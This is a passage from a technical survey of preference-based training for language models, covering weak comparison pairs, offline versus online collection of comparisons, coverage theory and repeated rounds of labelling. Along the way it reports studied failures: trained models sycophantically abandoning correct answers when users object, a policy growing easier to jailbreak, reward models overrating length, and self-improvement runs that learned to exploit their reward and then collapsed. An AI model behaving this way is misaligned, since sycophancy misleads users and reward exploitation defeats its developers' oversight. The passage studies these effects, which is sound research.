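These habits can be strong enough to predict which response is preferred. When Qwen3 4B's responses were preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's, they were longer in 82% of pairs. On school mathematics prompts, the researchers trained a simple classifier on formatting features such as bold text, but not length. Given one response from each model, it would pick the preferred one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another.

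Curci and colleagues also found much weaker results from such pairs than Geng and colleagues had. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, a one-billion-parameter model, on a standard dataset in which a language model had judged responses from many models, and its average score rose by 4.8 points. When they replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models, the average score changed by −0.1 points (the mean over several such pairs). With the seven-billion-parameter model in the same family, Geng and colleagues had gained 5.0 points from a single pair and 4.8 from the standard data.

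The two projects trained different models on responses from different pairs and used different benchmarks, so it is unclear why they disagree. Poor preferred responses are probably not the reason, since some of those used by Curci and colleagues came from models with about 30 billion parameters. They suggest instead that the policy learned the habits of the two models rather than the difference in quality. Drawing the responses from nine models instead of a single pair, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models they trained. That supports their explanation, but the results remained well below those from the judged data.

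### Traits that no comparison shows

A policy can also pick up behaviour that doesn't appear in the comparisons. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that all the models could answer correctly, then replied to each answer with one of 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to flat statements that the answer was wrong. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

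The comparisons contained no examples of this. Only 4% of them involved more than one turn of conversation, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 comparisons. If anything, the labels seemed to discourage agreement with false claims. When only one of two responses accepted a false premise from the user, it was preferred 10.6% of the time.

The change came mainly from the pairs written by Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. Qwen3 32B was 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3 0.6B to abandon a correct answer. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophantic agreement rate of 35%. Reversing the pairs lowered the rate to 0.6%, so the direction of the comparison mattered, as it had for bold headings. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of sycophantic agreement explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

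No small group of bad examples seemed to be responsible for the behaviour. The researchers removed up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had linked to it, and its rate barely changed. A developer who read the comparisons one by one would have found nothing obviously wrong. To notice the problem, the developer would have had to test the trained policy on a kind of conversation that the comparisons hardly covered.

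Training on rankings can also make a model less safe. After training on pairs in which Qwen 2.5 3B's responses were preferred to those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the model that had matched Tülu 3 on general benchmarks resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) less often than before. Its average score on three tests fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that the 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so the pairs favoured the worse model on this measure. This can't be the whole reason, because the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, and so did the Llama pairs, in which the preferred model was harder to jailbreak. The researchers suspect that the prompts shared by all these datasets gave the model too few useful examples about safety.

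### Whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions

Reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check makes models much more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets them solve problems that the base model (the model before this training) could not have solved even with many attempts.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. It measures how reliable a model is when $k=1$, and gives some idea of how many problems the model can solve at all when $k$ is in the hundreds.

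The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves 80% of problems with a success probability of 20% each, and the remaining 20% with a probability of 1%. Training raises the first probability to 70% but lowers the second to 0.1%:

| | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 98% |
| After training | 56% | 85% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who asks once, but it reaches fewer problems overall.

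*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after training and found that the trained models' reasoning abilities remained within those of their base models. The paper presents this as a limit of the methods then in use. It suggests that these methods may explore too little of the enormous space of possible texts, or that models may need several turns of interaction with an environment to gain really new experience.

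*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of this account but argues that the limit can move. Standard training often improves pass@1 while leaving pass@k for large $k$ unchanged or lower, because groups in which every sample fails contain no successful reasoning to reinforce. The model therefore learns least from problems just beyond its reach. The paper proposes a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems. This could work if practice on problems the model sometimes solves raises its chances on harder ones, until a correct answer to a harder problem appears among its samples. The paper's test for whether the limit has moved is whether the trained model solves problems that the base model failed with the same large number of attempts.

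The experiments on weak pairs don't settle the dispute. The model that wrote 81 headings produced text its starting version would practically never have sampled, but writing more headings takes no new skill. The mathematics gains were in ordinary benchmark scores, so they could have come from the model more reliably producing solutions it could already reach with more attempts.

Part of the disagreement also depends on how many attempts are enough, since a correct answer almost never has a probability of exactly zero. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it will almost certainly fail all 256 attempts in a test. If training then raises its success probability to 50%, the problem will count as newly solved under pass@256, while a test with ten million attempts would show that the base model could already solve it. But allowing many attempts also lets more lucky guesses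 pass as solutions when the checker looks only at the final answer. A model that guesses the right number 1% of the time, with no valid reasoning, will appear to solve the problem within 256 attempts 92% of the time.

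## Collecting comparisons once or throughout training

As training changes a policy, its responses start to differ from the ones that labellers compared. A developer can train on a fixed set of comparisons anyway, or keep collecting new ones throughout training.

### What "offline" and "online" mean

In offline collection, the developer gathers every comparison before training. In online collection, the developer gathers new comparisons during training, using responses from the current policy. In batched collection, which lies between the two, the developer collects a large batch, trains a policy on it, and samples from that policy to make the next batch.

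A response is on-policy if the current policy generated it. Strictly, every update makes earlier samples off-policy, although one small update changes the policy very little.

Researchers also call training "online" when the policy generates new responses but the source of judgement stays fixed. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with PPO, the policy generated new responses at every step, and a frozen reward model scored them without any person reading them.

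| Procedure | Responses | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | from before training | from before training |
| PPO with a frozen reward model | new at every step | scores from a model trained on earlier comparisons |
| Online collection of comparisons | new throughout training | new throughout training |

Fresh samples show what the current policy writes. Only fresh comparisons add information about which of those responses labellers prefer.

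### How fixed comparisons go out of date

Suppose a model's summaries of news articles run from 40 to 80 words, and labellers prefer an 80-word summary to a 40-word one 73% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that preference rate corresponds to a score gap of 1, so a reward model might learn to add 0.025 points per word. Training the policy on this reward then makes longer summaries more probable. When the policy writes a 240-word summary, the reward model scores it 4 points above an 80-word one, which predicts that labellers would prefer it 98% of the time. No labeller has seen a 240-word summary, and most might find it far too long.

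Distribution shift is the mismatch between the responses a reward model learned from and the responses it later has to score. If labellers compared a few of the 240-word summaries with shorter ones, the reward model would learn that extra words stop helping. With a fixed set of comparisons, nothing corrects the error, and the policy moves towards whichever responses the reward model overrates.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed this shift directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained policies on fresh samples labelled by a frozen preference model, and compared its labels with those of a larger model used in place of human labellers. The frozen model became less accurate as the policies moved away from the original data. The policies' quality rose at first and then declined.

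### Early tests with fresh comparisons

Christiano and colleagues used simulated robots and Atari games to test whether comparisons had to be collected throughout training. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, when the policy had learned almost nothing. This version performed poorly. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and a policy that maximised this part could behave bizarrely. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

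The failure likely happened because an untrained Pong player loses many points and wins very few, so the early clips contain little evidence that winning a point is good. Labelling errors cannot explain it, because a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons in this test.

In their full method, the researchers collected comparisons fastest at the start and then slowed down. When training had run twice as long, they answered about half as many queries per unit of time. This gave the reward model a reasonable start and left some labels for situations the policy reached later.

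Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of test on text with human labellers in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on two summarisation tasks and two style tasks, continuing a book passage in a positive tone or with vivid description. Labellers chose the best of four responses each time. In the offline runs, all four came from the starting model. In the online runs, the researchers kept sampling from the current policy and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far. Labellers from the same pool then compared the finished policies.

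| Task | Labels for each policy | Online policy preferred | Offline policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Online collection made no clear difference on the style tasks but helped with summaries. The researchers suggest that the style tasks needed very little data, since 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000. The offline policy's summaries of Reddit posts were often inaccurate.

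The size of the advantage is uncertain. The paper's introduction gives the Reddit figure as 71% rather than 64%. Training with human labellers was also too expensive to repeat many times, and results varied from run to run. For example, the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, although more data should not have made it worse.

### Why OpenAI moved to batches

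Fresh comparisons keep a reward model in line with labellers' current choices, including their bad habits. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but not copied ones. The online policies copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. This made the summaries accurate. Of the 30 news summaries the researchers checked, 29 contained only statements supported by the article, compared with 6 of 30 before training.

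But labellers also preferred a news article's first three sentences to a human-written summary 89% of the time. The researchers suspect that some labellers mainly checked for copying, because that is quick. They say online collection made such habits harder to catch, since the reward model might already have learned from a poor labeller's choices by the time they identified the labeller.

The online system was also hard to build and debug. Sampling, labelling, reward-model training and policy training all ran together, so a bug in one of them stopped everything. The researchers concluded that batched collection was the right compromise. Labels no longer had to arrive as quickly, which left time to check them, and the team could work on the reward model separately.

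The team adopted this plan in its next project, the summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues. They sent pairs to labellers in large batches and kept the reward model frozen while training the policy. Within each batch, the policy could still move beyond the responses that labellers had compared, so the KL penalty remained necessary.

### Training offline on an online run's data

Online training might do better simply because it covers more kinds of response. To test this, Tang and colleagues began with four public sets of comparisons, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They relabelled every pair with an 11-billion-parameter preference model and treated its preferences as the ground truth from then on.

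For offline training, the researchers trained a policy directly on these pairs. For online training, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, then used it to judge fresh samples from the policy, so online training started with no more information about the true standard than offline training did. Both used the identity preference optimisation (IPO) loss, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between two responses towards a fixed target instead of making it as large as possible.

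The researchers compared policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, since a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity both to improve and to exploit errors. At a given divergence, the online policies generally won more often against a fixed opponent, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. Tuning doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers tried many settings for offline training but used only one set for online training.

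They then saved every pair that an online run had generated, along with its label. Training offline on these pairs in the order they were generated would repeat the online run's updates, so the researchers shuffled the pairs, changing only their order. If coverage explained the advantage of online training, offline training on the shuffled pairs should have matched online training. Overall, it did little better than offline training on the original data.

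An online run compares two responses while the policy is likely to write either of them, so each update corrects something the policy currently does. After shuffling, many pairs arrive too early or too late for that. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the pairs do not have to match the current policy exactly.

Coverage mattered more in some conditions. On the chat dataset, training on the shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result. When the researchers replaced IPO with a loss that only trains the policy to imitate the preferred response, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. Larger policies also narrowed the gap on two of the three datasets in that comparison. How much order matters therefore depends on the loss and the model, and it may matter less for current models than for the 770-million-parameter policies in the main experiment.

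Training on better responses did not solve the problem either. The researchers sampled both responses in each pair from a finished online policy, which wrote much better responses than the starting model, and had the 11-billion-parameter model label the pairs. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

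How well a policy ranked responses poorly predicted how well it wrote them. Offline policies correctly ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs in the original dataset. Online policies ranked these pairs no better than chance but wrote better responses. Every type of training made the policy less likely to write the dataset's preferred responses, and offline training reduced this likelihood the most. A policy can satisfy an offline comparison by making both responses less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls more.

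### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities must add up to one, so any probability the ranked responses lose goes to other responses, many of which no labeller has compared. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyses when this can ruin a policy.

Suppose a starting model writes response 1 half the time, response 2 half the time, and response 3 almost never. Labellers compare the first two and like them equally. DPO's loss depends only on how the ratio between the probabilities of those two responses changes, so a policy that gives the three responses 50%, 50% and 0% has exactly the same loss as one that gives them 5%, 5% and 90%, even if response 3 is nonsense.

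This is the prompt offset again. Song and colleagues show that the problem remains even if DPO learns the level of the scores almost correctly. In their construction, the implied scores of responses 1 and 2 are both slightly too low. If the error is 0.1 and $\beta = 0.1$, each of these responses gets $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, times its ideal probability, which leaves 63% for response 3. If the starting model gives response 3 a probability of exactly zero, the KL penalty in the objective that DPO is supposed to maximise is infinite.

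The penalty does not prevent this because DPO applies it only through the responses in the dataset. DPO never samples from the trained policy, so it cannot detect that the policy now produces response 3.

### Global and partial coverage

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage for a guarantee of good performance. Global coverage means that some constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ satisfies

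$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every prompt, every response and every possible policy $\pi$. The coverage coefficient introduced earlier concerned only the ideal policy. Here the condition must also hold for a policy that always gives the same absurd response, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ has to be at least one divided by the probability of the rarest response.

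That requirement is impractical for text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, and some of them must have a probability below $10^{-470}$. Song and colleagues' bound on DPO's shortfall is proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}$, so it is too large to be useful without further assumptions about how the model generalises.

Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only partial coverage. The ratio has to stay below a constant only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model, because the training cannot end up outside that range. To see why, compare the trained policy with the starting model, which pays no KL penalty. The trained policy maximises the penalised reward, so it must do at least as well. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the average score can rise by at most $2R$, and the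 penalty cannot exceed that gain:

$$\beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le 2R \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence is at most 20. DPO has no such limit because nothing bounds the scores implied by its policy.

Partial coverage can still be poor. Suppose a policy gives 10% of its probability to a response that the starting model writes once in 100,000 samples, and divides the rest among the other responses in the same proportions as the starting model. The KL divergence is only about 0.83, but the ratio for that response is 10,000. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on KL divergence can allow enormous ratios, so their guarantee is useful only if the constant is reasonably small.

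In this theory, "online" means fresh samples scored by a frozen reward model. The comparisons are the same fixed set that DPO uses, and the researchers leave collecting fresh comparisons to future work. They show how fresh samples keep a policy close to its starting model, but these samples don't correct the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates 240-word summaries, reinforcement learning will still produce them, within the limit set by the penalty.

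The researchers also tested how much fresh samples can help when nobody labels or scores them. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), trains on fixed comparisons with DPO's loss, but also samples from the current policy to measure and penalise its KL divergence from the starting model. On summaries of Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO. Its KL divergence was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. PPO had a higher win rate than HyPO, but it needs a separate reward model.

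Training can also move probability from the ranked responses to better ones. Song and colleagues give an example in which responses share features and the best response is missing from the data. In this example, DPO can make the best response more probable while making both ranked responses less probable. Geng and colleagues found this helpful kind of extrapolation when they trained models on pairs of weak responses.

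### How fresh the samples need to be

Sampling from the latest policy at every step is slow because training and generation have to wait for each other. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how far the copy of the model that generates responses can lag behind the one in training. Their semi-online DPO updates the generating copy once every $s$ training steps. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when the copy never changes.

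The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. A frozen reward model scored the sampled responses to each prompt, and the researchers used DPO to train on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares responses with a reference model's.

| Training | Generating copy updated | Win rate |
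|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | every 5 steps | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | every step | 83.1% |
| GRPO | every step | 75.2% |

Offline DPO nearly doubled the win rate, but every method that refreshed the samples scored at least 22 points higher. Refreshing them every 10 steps gave almost the same result as refreshing them at every step.

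A longer lag also did no harm in mathematics, where a program checked the answers. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO and to 58.9% with semi-online DPO that refreshed only every 100 steps. The fully online methods scored between 58% and 59%. These results agree with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling does no harm.

Even with fresh samples, some groups were uniform and yielded no pair for DPO. When the researchers trained on mathematics and chat together, they had to skip roughly half of the mathematics prompts in each batch for this reason.

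Fresh samples can also reduce the amount of data training needs. *LIONs* (2024) started with a model already trained with DPO on 10,000 fixed pairs and added 10,000 pairs of the model's own responses. The resulting model scored about as well on chat benchmarks as one trained on 100,000 fixed pairs.

Researchers have since used semi-online training outside language. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses it to train a model that designs proteins, with programs that predict a protein's properties instead of a reward model. During training, the researchers sample at a higher temperature, which makes less likely choices more frequent, so that the candidates differ more.

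All three of these projects kept the judge fixed, as did Tang and colleagues, so their results measure the value of fresh samples. The evidence for fresh human comparisons comes from the older tests by Christiano and colleagues and by Ziegler and colleagues, which used much weaker models.

### When a policy's own samples teach it less

On-policy data do not help every model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO, either on other models' responses from UltraFeedback or on each model's own responses. One fixed preference model labelled all the pairs, so both kinds of data had the same labelling standard. The win rates are again from AlpacaEval.

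| Model | Before training | After training on other models' responses | After training on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, after SFT only | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

The model's own responses worked better for Llama-3, which Meta had already trained extensively. They worked worse for Zephyr and slightly harmed Phi-2.

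A second round of training changed the result for Zephyr. After it had trained on other models' responses, a round on its own responses raised its win rate to 33.3%, while another round on other models' responses raised it only to 23.8%. Phi-2 still did not benefit, as a round on its own responses after one on other models' responses lowered its win rate from 6.0% to 4.9%.

Sun, Li and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, a model benefits most from varied responses, and in the second from high-quality responses close to its own. On this account, Llama-3 was already in the second stage, Zephyr reached it after one round on other models' responses, and Phi-2 stayed in the first. Assigning stages this way mostly restates which data worked for which model, so the researchers also propose measuring the stage by estimating whether the fixed responses or the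 model's own are closer to the kind of text that the preference model favours. Phi-2 is weak support for the account because its changes were all less than two percentage points.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, who found that offline data worked best when it was close to the starting policy. The difference in starting policies may explain this. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs on all the responses in the comparison data, both preferred and rejected, so it could already write most kinds of response in that data. UltraFeedback contained responses from models that were much better at the task than Zephyr, and Zephyr could not produce such responses by sampling from itself.

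Fixed data can include responses from people and stronger models. For example, an editor can write a summary of the factory article that contains no invented figure, and a labeller can compare it with the policy's attempts. DPO can learn from that comparison because its loss works with responses from any source, whereas standard GRPO learns only from the policy's own samples.

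## What repeated rounds of collection achieve and where they stop helping

Training on a ranked batch makes the preferred kind of response more common, so the next batch is better on average. In the factory example, all four summaries contained an invented number of job losses, and the labeller could only choose the least bad. Suppose the update makes accurate summaries a little more probable, and one appears in the next batch. The labeller can now rank a summary that leaves the figure out above those that invent one. A few rounds later, most candidates may be accurate, and the labeller compares them on clarity and completeness, which mattered much less when every summary was wrong.

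### Five rounds from one in a thousand

Suppose a policy meets the standard on a certain kind of prompt with probability p = 0.1%. In each round, the developer draws 4,000 samples, has labellers compare them in 2,000 pairs, and trains on the comparisons. Suppose also that each round multiplies the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, by four. A pair shows directly that success beats failure only if it contains one success and one failure, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$.

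| Rounds completed | Success probability | Expected mixed pairs in the next 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 16 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 62 |
| 3 | 6.0% | 226 |
| 4 | 20% | 650 |
| 5 | 51% | 1,000 |
| 6 | 80% | 631 |
| 7 | 94% | 217 |

Five rounds take the policy from 0.1% to about 51%, using 20,000 samples and yielding about 960 mixed pairs. Drawing all 20,000 samples from the starting policy would have yielded only about 20 mixed pairs.

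Now suppose the policy starts with a success rate of one in a million. With the same multiplier, it would reach 51% in only ten rounds. But there is a 99.6% chance that the first 4,000 samples contain no success, and without one the multiplier has no effect. At this rate, the first success would take 250 rounds on average.

The constant multiplier is optimistic even at 0.1%, because four mixed pairs provide little evidence and the first batch has a 1.8% chance of containing none. A constant multiplier also requires progress to accumulate across rounds. If the KL penalty always refers to the starting model, as in standard DPO, the ideal policy is the same in every round, and more rounds only bring the trained policy closer to it.

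### How coverage improves from round to round

Kim and colleagues proved that a learner that uses only the starting policy's samples can need ten times as many comparisons when coverage is ten times worse. They also proved that sampling again from each new policy avoids most of this increase if the batches are large enough.

Their procedure, on-policy DPO, samples pairs of responses from the latest policy, obtains labels, and trains on that batch alone. It measures the KL penalty from the starting model throughout. The proof relies on several assumptions:

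- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with no systematic error in the judge.
- Every policy the learner can reach is the starting model reweighted by $\exp(\theta \cdot \phi(x,y))$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and response, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$.
- The ideal policy is one of these, and its weights lie within a distance $R$ of the starting model's.
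- The ideal policy's own responses vary in every feature, so that comparisons can reveal every weight.
- Coverage worsens in a regular way as a policy moves away from the ideal one.

The second assumption is the furthest from practice, because a real network's features change during training.

Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage that any policy within distance $r$ of the ideal can have, with larger values meaning worse coverage. It is never more than $e^{2r}$, which is about 22,000 at a distance of 5, about 400 at 3 and about 7 at 1. A policy that moves closer to the ideal therefore produces much more informative samples. If $r_k$ is the bound on the distance after $k$ rounds and $n$ is the number of pairs per round, one update gives

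$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\approx\; \text{constant} \times \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. A smaller distance improves coverage, and better coverage reduces the next distance. The first batch has to be large enough to start this process, which means that $n$ must be at least of the order of $C(R)$. Below this threshold the theorem gives no guarantee.

An offline learner needs on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case to come within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the ideal policy. On-policy DPO needs about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with a batch on the order of $C(R)$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, whichever is larger. If $R = 5$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C(R) = 10{,}000$, then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the offline learner needs a million comparisons and on-policy DPO needs four rounds of 10,000. The constants in the theorem are large, so these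 figures show how the requirements scale but would be a poor guide to a labelling budget.

The policy also stops improving at a level that depends on the batch size. Once coverage is good, the remaining error comes mostly from the limited number of labels in one batch, and repeating rounds of the same size does not reduce it. Under a slightly stronger assumption about coverage, Kim and colleagues show that the middle rounds can be small. The first batch must be large because coverage is poor, and the last must be large because the policy is by then close to the ideal and improving it further requires precise estimates.

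The analysis also covers a variant that draws half of each batch from a distribution designed in advance to represent every feature. This variant needs only two rounds, and the number of comparisons required no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. However, computing the distribution requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt.

### Gains in the first few rounds

In their first experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model instead of labellers. They ran on-policy DPO for five rounds and the offline version for five passes over the first round's data. Another language model judged both against the starting model. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy version won clearly, while the offline version levelled off after its first pass and then got slightly worse.

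The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat prompts, again with a fixed reward model as the judge. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval. REBEL trains the policy to reproduce the differences between the reward model's scores.

| Method | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO | 32.0% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | – | – |
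| REBEL | 32.0% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with calibration | 32.0% | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

Offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes over its data. On-policy DPO was below that after one round and above it after two. On-policy DPO gained 7.9 points in the first round, 3.3 in the second and 2.3 in the third.

REBEL's decline after the third round is less than one point, but Kim and colleagues had predicted it. REBEL measures each round's change from the previous policy. If every round is solved perfectly, the first multiplies the starting probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, the second multiplies them by the same factor again, and after $K$ rounds the policy is

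$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. As $K$ grows, almost all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response. The calibrated version subtracts the part of the reward that the policy has already absorbed, and it was still improving in the fifth round.

### Weekly rounds with human labellers

Developers were collecting comparisons in rounds well before this theory existed. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly once a week. Crowdworkers talked with the latest policies and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers added these comparisons to the existing ones, trained new reward models on all of them, and then trained new policies. They had found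 that reward models became unreliable at high scores, which they attributed to having too few comparisons between good responses. The newer policies could produce the good responses needed for more of these comparisons.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. So the researchers ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies, trained only for helpfulness with identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons between responses mostly from early models. The other used the same number, split evenly between those early responses, responses a reward model had picked as the best of several, and responses from policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is some of the best evidence that better candidates help when people do the labelling, although the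 two new sources made up two thirds of the second dataset and the test does not separate their effects.

A round of collection can also push the candidates in the wrong direction. For harmlessness, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful responses and choose the more harmful of each pair. The conversation then continued from the chosen response. The comparisons therefore covered bad behaviour thoroughly but included few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Some early policies learned to give the same exaggerated answer, such as advice to seek therapy, to any remotely sensitive question.

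Meta collected human comparisons in weekly batches for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). Labellers wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two versions of the model, making more than 1.4 million comparisons in total. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected fresh comparisons using the latest models to keep the reward model accurate. The project went through five versions of the chat model.

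The third version was worse than the first two at writing rhyming lines. Meta had trained it only on the best samples from the second version, so it could lose abilities that those samples rarely showed. From then on, Meta included the best samples from all earlier versions. *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar cycle in which each round added new comparisons and new samples from the latest models. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. Some later developers did not rely on their own model's samples. Olmo 3's developers, for example, used pairs written by two outside models.

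### Finer distinctions are harder to label

As the candidates improve, the differences between them usually get smaller. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74% accuracy on pairs from the early models, 70% on pairs of best-of-several responses, and 67% on pairs from the later policies. They read the decline as a sign that the candidates had become better and harder to tell apart.

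*Llama 2* reports a more direct measurement, since its labellers also recorded how strongly they preferred the response they chose. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness reward model picked the same response as the labellers 81% of the time when they had marked it as significantly better. When they had marked it as negligibly better or were unsure, agreement was 55%, little more than chance.

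For Llama 3, Meta discarded pairs in which the two responses were similar and kept those with a clear preference. This filtering makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also means that a round of the same size yields fewer usable comparisons as the policy improves.

*DRIFT* (2025), a paper on learning from dissatisfied users, reviews methods in which a model repeatedly ranks its own samples and trains on the result. It reports that the preferred and rejected responses can become too similar for training to learn much from them. Its own method keeps them different by using responses that users complained about as the rejected ones and fresh samples as the preferred ones.

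With a fixed task, the gains can run out within a few rounds. *ImProver 2* (2026) trains a model on comparisons between its own rewrites of mathematical proofs, with goals such as making the proofs shorter or more modular. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, and later rounds brought no further gain or made the model worse. The paper attributes this to saturation, meaning that the model had already learned the most common and useful kinds of rewriting, so the new comparisons contained fewer real improvements and more noise. The best round also differed between measures, so the researchers had to choose which version of the model to keep for each measure.

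### A series of wins has no zero

Suppose labellers prefer each new policy to the one before it 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a gap of 1 point per round, so after five rounds the latest policy is 5 points above the first and would beat it 99.3% of the time. If the first policy's responses scored −10 on a scale where 0 marks the lowest acceptable quality, the latest policy's responses would score −5. The comparisons would be the same if the first policy's responses had scored +10.

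Meta linked its rounds by drawing candidates from both the new model and the previous one, which showed whether the new model had got worse. Bai and colleagues tracked their policies with Elo scores, which come from chess and also depend only on differences, and reported them relative to the model at the start of training. The rankings still don't determine the prompt offset, however many such links a developer adds.

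Comparing a model with an outside reference is more informative than comparing it only with its own earlier versions. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose conversations and found that crowdworkers preferred the model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time, though the paper advises caution about this result.

### Errors that every round repeats

In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, on-policy DPO converges to the preferences of whichever judge supplies the labels, so a method that converges faster also learns that judge's errors faster. Their bound for methods that learn from a reward model's scores includes a term for that model's error, which neither more rounds nor larger batches can reduce.

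Whether the error keeps growing depends on which model the KL penalty is measured from. Suppose a reward model overrates a confident tone by half of $\beta$. If the developer always measures the penalty from the starting model, this mistake multiplies the odds of a confident response by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, regardless of the number of rounds. If the developer instead measures it from the previous round's policy, the factor after five rounds is $e^{2.5}$, about 12.

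A judge that changes along with the policy can be worse still. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with their own majority answer as the standard of correctness. At first both the answers and the standard improved, but with prolonged training the models learned to exploit the reward, and performance suddenly collapsed.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a related result about computer programs, without rankings. A search accepts a new program whenever it completes more tasks within a time limit, while the true score counts all the tasks it would complete with unlimited time. The paper shows that every accepted update can raise the time-limited score while lowering the true score. For example, suppose a program solves one task within the limit and nine more after it, for a time-limited score of 1 and a true score of 10. The search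 would replace it with a program that solves two tasks within the limit and no others, and the true score would fall to 2. The paper recommends a fixed limit for ordinary rounds and an occasional check with a longer one.

### How the candidates lose variety

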